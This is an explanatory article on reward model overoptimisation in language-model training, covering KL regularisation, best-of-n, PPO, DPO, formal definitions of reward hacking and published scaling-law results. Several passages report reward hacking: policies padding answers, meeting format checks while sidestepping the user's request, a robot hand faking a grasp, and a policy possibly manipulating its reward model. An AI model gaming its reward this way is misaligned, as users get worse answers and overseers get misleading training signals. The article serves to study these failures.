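# Reward model overoptimisation and spurious features under KL regularisation

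## Learning an objective from comparisons and optimising it

Developers train most conversational language models in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues text, and supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues teaches it to answer like an assistant. A further stage is meant to improve the quality of the answers. Quality is hard to write down as a formula, so developers learn a measure of it from data. People compare pairs of answers, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the first model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward model overoptimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising during this training while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. Developers commonly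 add a penalty on distance from the starting model, called KL regularisation, but overoptimisation can still occur.

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. This distribution is called a policy, written π(y | x). The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference optimisation. The true reward is the quality we want from a response. The proxy reward, r(x, y), is the learned score that training actually increases, and the reward model is the model that produces it.

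### From comparisons to scores

The standard pipeline, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), starts by sampling two responses to the same prompt from the fine-tuned model. A labeller then marks the better one. Labellers often find it easier to compare responses than to write expert demonstrations, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a single number and makes the probability of preferring A to B depend on the difference alone:

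P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so a difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that the labeller picks A, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The model cannot represent circular preferences, in which most labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some recent evidence suggests that one number can still capture real judgements well. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection had annotators rate responses on attributes such as correctness, clarity and tone. A factor analysis of the ratings showed one dominant "quality" factor, which correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. Coverage of the request weighed most in that factor when annotators judged early, weak checkpoints, and focus gained weight as the checkpoints improved.

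The reward model itself is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. Training minimises, over all comparisons in the data, the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the one that lost. This is the negative log-probability of the observed choice. If the winner scores one point higher than the loser, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Each training step therefore widens the gap in the direction of the label, and does so most strongly where the current scores have the order wrong.

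This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, and subtracting 2 from the score of every response to another, changes no predicted preference. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by such a prompt-dependent constant, and equivalent functions cannot be distinguished using comparison data. A proxy reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. Researchers fix the constant by convention. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

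### The penalised objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, the simplest plan would be to train the policy for the highest possible score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for holding it back. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was fitted to, and a policy without restraint tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety. Both call for a measure of how far the policy has moved, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

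KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a policy produces only responses that have total probability p under the reference policy, and keeps their relative proportions, its divergence is log(1/p). This is 0.69 nats when p is a half and 6.9 nats when p is one in a thousand. Because the average is over the new policy's responses, the divergence grows quickly when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy almost never would, and much less when it drops a response that used to be common.

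The KL-regularised objective puts a price on this movement. For each prompt, training seeks the policy that maximises

(average proxy reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β is the price per nat, in units of reward, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The best policy has an explicit form:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The formula divides each response's proxy reward by β, exponentiates the result, multiplies it by the response's reference probability, and divides by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. To see that π_β is optimal, note that the objective for any policy π equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π_β maximises the objective. The arbitrary constant in the scores does not affect π_β, because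 it multiplies every term for a prompt by the same factor, which dividing by Z(x) removes.

An invented example makes the mechanics concrete. A prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

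At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, e ≈ 2.7 and e³ ≈ 20.1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives weights of 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, and dividing by their sum, 2.38, gives the fourth column. C's probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.42, and the average proxy reward rises from 0.40 to 1.55, at a divergence of about 0.68 nats. Halving β squares the multipliers, which raises C's probability to about 0.89, the average proxy reward to 2.74 and the divergence to about 2.37 nats.

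Now suppose that C's score of 3 is an error and its true reward is 0, the same as A's, while the other two scores are correct. The average true reward is 0.25 under the reference policy, 0.29 at β = 1 and 0.08 at β = 0.5, even though the average proxy reward rose both times. The formula multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its score divided by β, whether or not the score is correct. Overrating a response by 3 points therefore multiplies its odds relative to any other response by exp(3/β), which is 20 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 0.5.

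### Best-of-n, PPO and DPO

For a real language model, nobody can compute π_β directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Practical methods approximate π_β or trade reward against divergence in some other way.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. The standard formula for the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.84 nats for n = 16. Divergence grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues used n as high as 60,000, which gives only about 10 nats. Because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, the size of a scoring error matters only if it changes that ranking.

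*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is in general an upper bound on the divergence. Its counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. As n increases, the policy approaches always returning the better one, so its divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. In the example with A, B and C, best-of-16 returns C 56% of the time at a true divergence of about 1.58 nats, compared with the formula's 1.84. The gap closes when every response is so improbable that n draws rarely contain a repeat. Beirami and colleagues bound the gap by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. The formula is therefore close to exact for long free-form answers and moderate n, but it can be far too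 high for short answers.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights. In each round, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training code subtracts β · (log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)) from each score. Averaged over many responses, this subtracted term is the KL penalty. The update then raises the probability of responses whose total is higher than a second network, the critic, predicted, and lowers the probability of the others. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy. Gao and colleagues point out that this slows the drift from the starting model even when β is zero, as it was in most of their runs.

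Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. They rearranged the exponential solution to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels when this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry model. The result is the ordinary reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. DPO minimises this loss directly on the comparison data, with no sampling during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or improved on PPO-based training in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Its underlying objective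 is still the KL-regularised one, with the same β and the same assumption about how people choose.

### What developers use in 2026

DPO remains in use, mostly as one stage among several. The open *Olmo 3* (2025) models go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert counts Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 among the open recipes that report broad gains from a DPO stage. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) puts an online version of DPO last, after reinforcement learning. This version uses a reward model to score the policy's own fresh responses, which brings back the separate learned score that DPO had removed. Beirami and colleagues describe how best-of-n is used both as a baseline for spending more computation at inference and to select responses for fine-tuning a model.

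Several large reinforcement learning recipes now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where earlier ones used PPO. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each by its reward relative to the rest of the group, so any constant that the reward model adds to every response to that prompt cancels out. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describe training with GRPO.

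A larger change is to replace the reward model with a program that checks the output, by comparing the final answer with a known one in mathematics or by running tests in coding. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), otherwise keeps the RLHF objective. *PaperGym* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant post-training paradigm for reasoning. One motive for it was concern about reward hacking, in which the policy collects reward without doing the task well. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 chose rule-based rewards because they had found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning.

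Labs still use learned rewards for tasks that programs cannot check. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA uses verifiable rewards in the primary stage and RLHF afterwards to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. For the 3.5 generation, NVIDIA trains a separate "alignment teacher" mainly by RLHF, then distils its behaviour into the final model. The form of the learned reward has also changed. For hard-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response against a written rubric before judging it. DeepSeek trains one network to serve as both policy and judge. Reflection's judge compares each response with a fixed response from another model and returns one of five verdicts, which the training code maps to a number between 0 and 1. Reflection had tried scoring responses individually,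 but the scores within each group spanned only about a quarter of the reward range. Reflection still uses the Bradley–Terry model in evaluation, to turn the results of pairwise comparisons into ratings.

These newer rewards are still proxies. Rubrics break quality into explicit criteria, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the policy is trained to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which can differ from what the rubric's writer wanted. Programs have the same weakness when they test only part of a task. Reflection trained its model on instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required length or format. When the reward came from the program alone, the model learned to satisfy the constraint but sidestep the user's request, so Reflection gave the reward only if a judge also found that the response addressed the request.

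The KL penalty is less standard than it was in the original pipeline. Lambert still calls it the main way to control overoptimisation in practice, but the five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) had no KL term. NVIDIA uses KL divergence at a different point in the pipeline, to merge its specialised teachers into one model. It minimises the KL divergence from the student to the relevant teacher on the student's own responses. It also assigns 5 to 10% of the prompts to a frozen copy of the student's starting checkpoint, which acts as a reference policy on those prompts.

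## What counts as overoptimisation, and what does not

Write Ĵ(π) for the average proxy reward under a policy π, and J(π) for the average true reward. Overoptimisation is the regime in which further optimisation raises Ĵ and lowers J. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give essentially this definition, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) applies it to successive policies in a training run. A step from π to π′ signals overoptimisation if

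Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π),

where J comes from an assessment independent of the proxy.

A policy can be overoptimised and still be better than the model it started from, because the condition concerns the direction in which true reward is changing. In the invented example with responses A, B and C, as β shrinks, the average true reward rises from 0.25 to a peak of about 0.31 when β is about 1.54, then falls. It drops below 0.25 only when β is less than about 0.84. At β = 1, the policy is therefore past the peak but still better than the reference policy.

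### Overfitting, goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking

A reward model overfits when it predicts the labels on its training pairs much better than the labels on fresh pairs of the same kind. Developers can check for this with held-out comparisons before they train a policy. Overoptimisation can occur even when the reward model passes that check, because training moves the policy towards responses that were rare in both the training and held-out pairs. In the three-response example, only about one random pair in ten compares C with a different response, so the error in C's score has little effect on a held-out test. The optimised policy at β = 0.5 produces C 89% of the time. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting has the same general structure as overoptimisation, since the proxy is performance on a finite sample while the goal also includes performance on new data.

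Goal misgeneralisation differs from overoptimisation in that the training feedback is correct. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes it as the pursuit of unintended objectives despite such feedback. Under the semi-formal definition that Di Langosco and colleagues gave in 2022, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises it, the policy earns low true reward and its behaviour is easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as behaviour without one. Suppose every training prompt calls for a detailed explanation, and the reward model rightly scores detailed answers highly. A policy that later writes 500 words in reply to a yes-or-no question has misgeneralised. If the training prompts had included yes-or-no questions and the reward model had wrongly given 500-word replies high scores, the policy would have learned the habit from bad feedback, which is overoptimisation. The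 reward model can also generalise badly from correct labels and so give the policy wrong scores.

Reward hacking is the broadest of these terms. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses it for any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, whether through a flawed reward signal or a loophole in the training environment, such as a software bug. Gao and colleagues treat overoptimisation of reward models as a special case. Some reward hacking does not count as overoptimisation, because true reward never declines. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes, an exploit may be present from the start of training, or may raise the proxy reward without changing the quality of the work.

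### Two formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could possibly make things worse. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

This is the same inequality as before, but the two policies can now be any two members of the set, not only successive steps in a training run.

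Their first example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point of true reward when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another choice. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving parts out of a reward is harmless only if the omitted parts together never outweigh a part that remains.

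The robot either cleans each room or does not, so it has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Language models are different because they sample responses with adjustable probabilities. Over the set of all such policies, the only unhackable pairs are those in which one reward scores all policies equally or both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

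A proxy can rank every response correctly and still rank policies wrongly, because a policy's average reward is linear in its response probabilities. Suppose three responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 4 and proxy rewards 0, 3 and 4. A policy that chooses between the worst and best responses with equal probability averages 2 on both scales. A policy that always gives the middle response earns 3 on the proxy but only 1 in true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy must preserve the order of the true rewards and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

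Skalse and colleagues also show that considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, does not help. Their theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and all policies sufficiently close to it. The set of policies within a positive KL budget of the reference policy has this property if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. A KL budget therefore cannot make an imperfect proxy unhackable in this sense, although it can limit the damage from a reversal.

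Skalse and colleagues say that the definition is arguably too strict. A reversal of any size counts, however unlikely training is to encounter it. The definition is also symmetric, so a pair counts as hackable if some policy has low proxy reward and high true reward, even if training would never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability does not guarantee that hacking will occur, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* adds that it does not determine whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful.

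Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that picks out actual failures. They argue that it has to meet two requirements. It should exclude rewards that nobody would have chosen as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and it should specify how low true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. They use the reference policy, which they call the base policy, for both purposes:

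1. The proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation over responses drawn from π_ref.
2. A policy π optimised for the proxy satisfies J(π) < J(π_ref).

The first condition reflects how designers choose proxies. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues trained autonomous cars to maximise it, and the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left traffic on the ramps at a standstill. Their language-model experiment used a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy without a penalty reduced the average true reward from the reference policy's 16.37 to 9.16.

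In the A, B and C example, proxy and true reward have a correlation of about 0.47 under the reference policy, so the proxy qualifies. The policy at β = 0.5 is reward hacking by this definition and the policy at β = 1 is not, even though both are past the peak. The definition misses overoptimisation that reverses only part of the earlier gains. Maximising the proxy with rewards 0, 3 and 4 is not reward hacking by this definition either, because the resulting policy always gives the response with the highest true reward, but Skalse and colleagues would call that proxy hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the correlation-based definition as the less strict of the two.

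The correlation condition permits arbitrarily large errors on responses that the reference policy almost never produces. The correlation also changes with the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, because it pools responses to different prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues use their definition to derive a penalty based on chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

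Neither definition explains why true reward falls. Explanations usually start from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Answer length, used as a proxy for quality, can illustrate all of them.

In **regressional Goodhart**, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy selects for both. For example, an answer can be long because it contains more information or because it is wordy, so the longest answer in a batch is probably both more informative and wordier than average.

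How much of the gain is real follows from a short calculation. Let the true reward X and the noise Z be independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ² and τ², and let the proxy be P = X + Z. Choose a number k and write X = kP + E, where E is whatever remains. The covariance of X and P is σ² and the variance of P is σ² + τ², so E is uncorrelated with P when

k = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

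P and E are jointly normal and uncorrelated, so they are independent, and E averages zero at every value of P. A response with proxy reward p therefore has an expected true reward of kp. With equal variances, k is one half, so on average half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. If length followed this model, an answer 200 words longer than average would contain, on average, 100 words' worth of extra information.

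Best-of-n and the exact solution π_β both favour responses based on the score alone, so the same fraction applies to their averages. More noise makes the fraction smaller but never negative. When the noise variance is nine times the signal variance, a tenth of the gain is still real. Under these assumptions, the regressional form alone cannot make true reward fall. Gao and colleagues prove the formula and an approximate version for small bounded noise. Because true reward eventually fell in their experiments, they infer that either the noise violated the assumptions or another mechanism was at work.

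El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. When large errors are extremely rare, as with normal noise, a very high score still requires some real quality. When the discrepancy has a long tail, a very high score may come almost entirely from a large error, and optimising the measure can become counterproductive. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the regressional form belongs under Goodhart's law, since the original law does not seem to have been about this effect.

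**Extremal.** Optimisation moves the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose the training answers run from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones are better. A reward model that extends this trend will prefer 2,000 words to 300. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. The reward model may have learned too simple a rule, such as a straight line where the true curve bends just beyond the data. Or it may have learned the right rule for the observed range, but a different rule applies outside it, for instance once answers are too long for readers to finish. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to be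 the main reason true reward fell in their experiments. They also report that in other experiments optimised policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better.

**Causal.** Length and quality may correlate only because informativeness increases both. If so, lengthening an answer directly, such as by repeating the question or adding a summary, does not change its quality. Best-of-n selects from answers the reference policy wrote, and the longer ones still tend to be informative, but training that changes how the policy writes can add length without adding information. Gao and colleagues expected the causal form to behave much like the regressional one in their data.

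In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. If a developer pays contractors for sample answers according to the reward model's score, contractors who discover that long answers score well have a reason to pad them. The policy itself could be the exploiting agent if it actively manipulated the reward model. Gao and colleagues judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for more capable models.

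The four forms often occur together. A single policy may write longer answers partly because of noise in the scores, partly because padding is easy, and partly because the reward model has never seen an answer of that length.

### Three cases that test the definitions

If the proxy keeps rising while true reward levels off, this is not overoptimisation by the strict definition, because true reward has not fallen. If the plateau is above the reference policy's true reward, it is not reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense either. Usage is looser than these definitions, however. Aouad and colleagues mention plateaus and declines together when they introduce the problem, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe further optimisation as "ineffective or harmful". El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish the two cases most clearly, using a weak Goodhart's law for useless optimisation and a strong one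 for harmful optimisation. A plateau is still undesirable, because the policy moves further from the reference policy without gaining true reward. The widening gap Ĵ − J is a natural warning sign, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cautions that its size is meaningful only if both rewards share a scale, and recommends reporting the two separately in any case.

If the labellers themselves prefer the flashy answer and the reward model predicts their choices perfectly, whether a flashier policy is overoptimised depends on what we mean by true reward. If we mean the labellers' approval, proxy and true reward agree and there is nothing to exploit. If we mean how well the answer serves the person who asked, true reward can fall while every labeller is satisfied. Gao and colleagues count this gap between the labels and what people actually want as a second source of overoptimisation.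 They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same labellers would not correct the error. Experiments that use a gold reward model, a large reward model standing in for the true reward, cannot detect it, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition in such experiments. The gold model can also have exploitable errors. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack their stand-in for true reward, so they did not train a language model directly on it.

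In the third case, answers grow longer because good answers to these prompts are longer. If the extra text consists of missing steps or needed caveats, true reward rises with the proxy and the change is not a failure under any definition. Increased length alone is therefore not evidence of overoptimisation. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, stress that features such as length are partly informative about quality, so they are hard to classify as simply good or bad. One training run can also contain both useful and redundant growth. Going from 80 to 200 words might supply a missing explanation, and going from 200 to 400 might only repeat it. Length and proxy reward would rise steadily throughout, so only a separate measurement of quality could show where overoptimisation began.

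## How true quality changes as optimisation increases

To trace how true reward changes during optimisation, researchers have to score responses at many points along a run. Human ratings are too expensive for this, because the differences are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human labellers with a gold reward model and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reused this design, explains that the size difference imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture completely.

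### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues took their 6-billion-parameter gold model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.2 billion in most runs. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of these pairs to test the proxies. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and measured the gold score in standard deviations, with the starting policy's average at zero.

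As a measure of distance they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d at larger distances, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas describe the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data for each method and reward model. The constant a determines the early improvement, and b determines the loss that eventually outweighs it.

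The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning it is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Putting these values of d back into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
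| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to n ≈ 147, and the average response is then one standard deviation better than at the start. Under this law, overshooting the peak a little lowers the gain only slightly, to 0.95 at n = 1,000. The gain falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000 and disappears at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt.

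Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the earlier part of each run and comparing it with the rest, but this test was weaker because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also cannot hold close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but a variant with a finite slope extrapolated substantially worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

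Both laws describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score at n = 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a sentence about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

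KL also grows at very different rates under the two methods. Under best-of-n, it grows only with log n. Under PPO without a KL penalty, it grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, and both the improvement and the decline required far more KL than under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold and reached a higher gold peak.

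### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size and let only b fall as the proxy grew. The position of the peak depends exponentially on a/b, so small changes in b move it a lot. With a = 1, for instance, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

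With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance, and optimising against them raised the gold score by almost nothing. Repeated passes over the same data did not help. Guessing gives a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Above the threshold, more data raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not cross the threshold much earlier, but Gao and colleagues were cautious about this finding because other internal results at OpenAI contradicted it. They also found no clean relationship between the amount of data and the constants a and b.

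"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a stronger effect of policy size when training policies on creative writing. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. When these judges reasoned before answering, the gold rating peaked around training step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Smaller policies were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation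 in nats of KL divergence rather than training steps, so both results could hold if the larger policies moved further from their starting point per step.

### What a KL penalty changed

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with different values of β had the same gold score when they reached the same KL, and a larger β made a run settle at a smaller KL. For the gold score, adding a penalty was therefore equivalent to stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so they left it out of their other experiments.

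They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and mostly used PPO's default settings. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

Two policies with equal gold scores can still behave differently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that if a KL-penalised policy has a higher proxy score than an early-stopped policy at the same KL, the two must be different policies.

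Later work casts doubt on how general the finding is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, though training may need more steps to reach that KL. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested periodic resets, which replace the reference policy with the current one, and found that they gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward than a smaller β. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference policy also improved on a fixed β, but by less. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), runs with a KL penalty improved the gold reward consistently only near the starting policy. A constraint that kept the policy to responses like those in the reward model's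 training data avoided overoptimisation further from the starting policy. The gold reward at a given KL therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the reward model.

With a penalty in place, the gold score may level off without falling much. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps at β = 0.005. To compare gains in proxy and gold reward, they measured both in standard deviations of the fine-tuned starting models' scores. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, depending on the policy and proxy. Yet the gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In single runs with other penalties, the drop was 0.067 at β = 0.001 and at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and β = 0.05. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, which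 limits how far the policy can drift. Their explanation is compatible with early stopping, because a run held close to the peak stays where the curve is nearly flat.

A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β between 0.1 and 0.002 in online DPO. The peak gold rating, measured in Elo points (a scale based on pairwise comparisons), rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, although it did not rise at every step. Over this range, weaker regularisation improved both the proxy and the gold ratings, as expected before the peak.

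### The same pattern without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found overoptimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC, even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. All three methods use the implicit reward margin between the preferred and the rejected response. DPO always rewards a larger margin, but by less as the margin grows. IPO aims for a fixed margin, and SLiC rewards a larger margin only up to a threshold.

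Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons and seven values of β. In place of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As KL increased, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC). With small values of β, most runs did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL continued to grow. IPO was the least affected, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no overoptimisation. The pattern also appeared when they trained Gemma2-2b with DPO and SLiC on a dialogue dataset.

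Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall as d increases, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right.

Model size mattered more in these DPO experiments than policy size did for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference policy and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation. In DPO the same network serves as policy and implicit reward model, so the stronger effect of size may reflect the benefit of a larger reward model.

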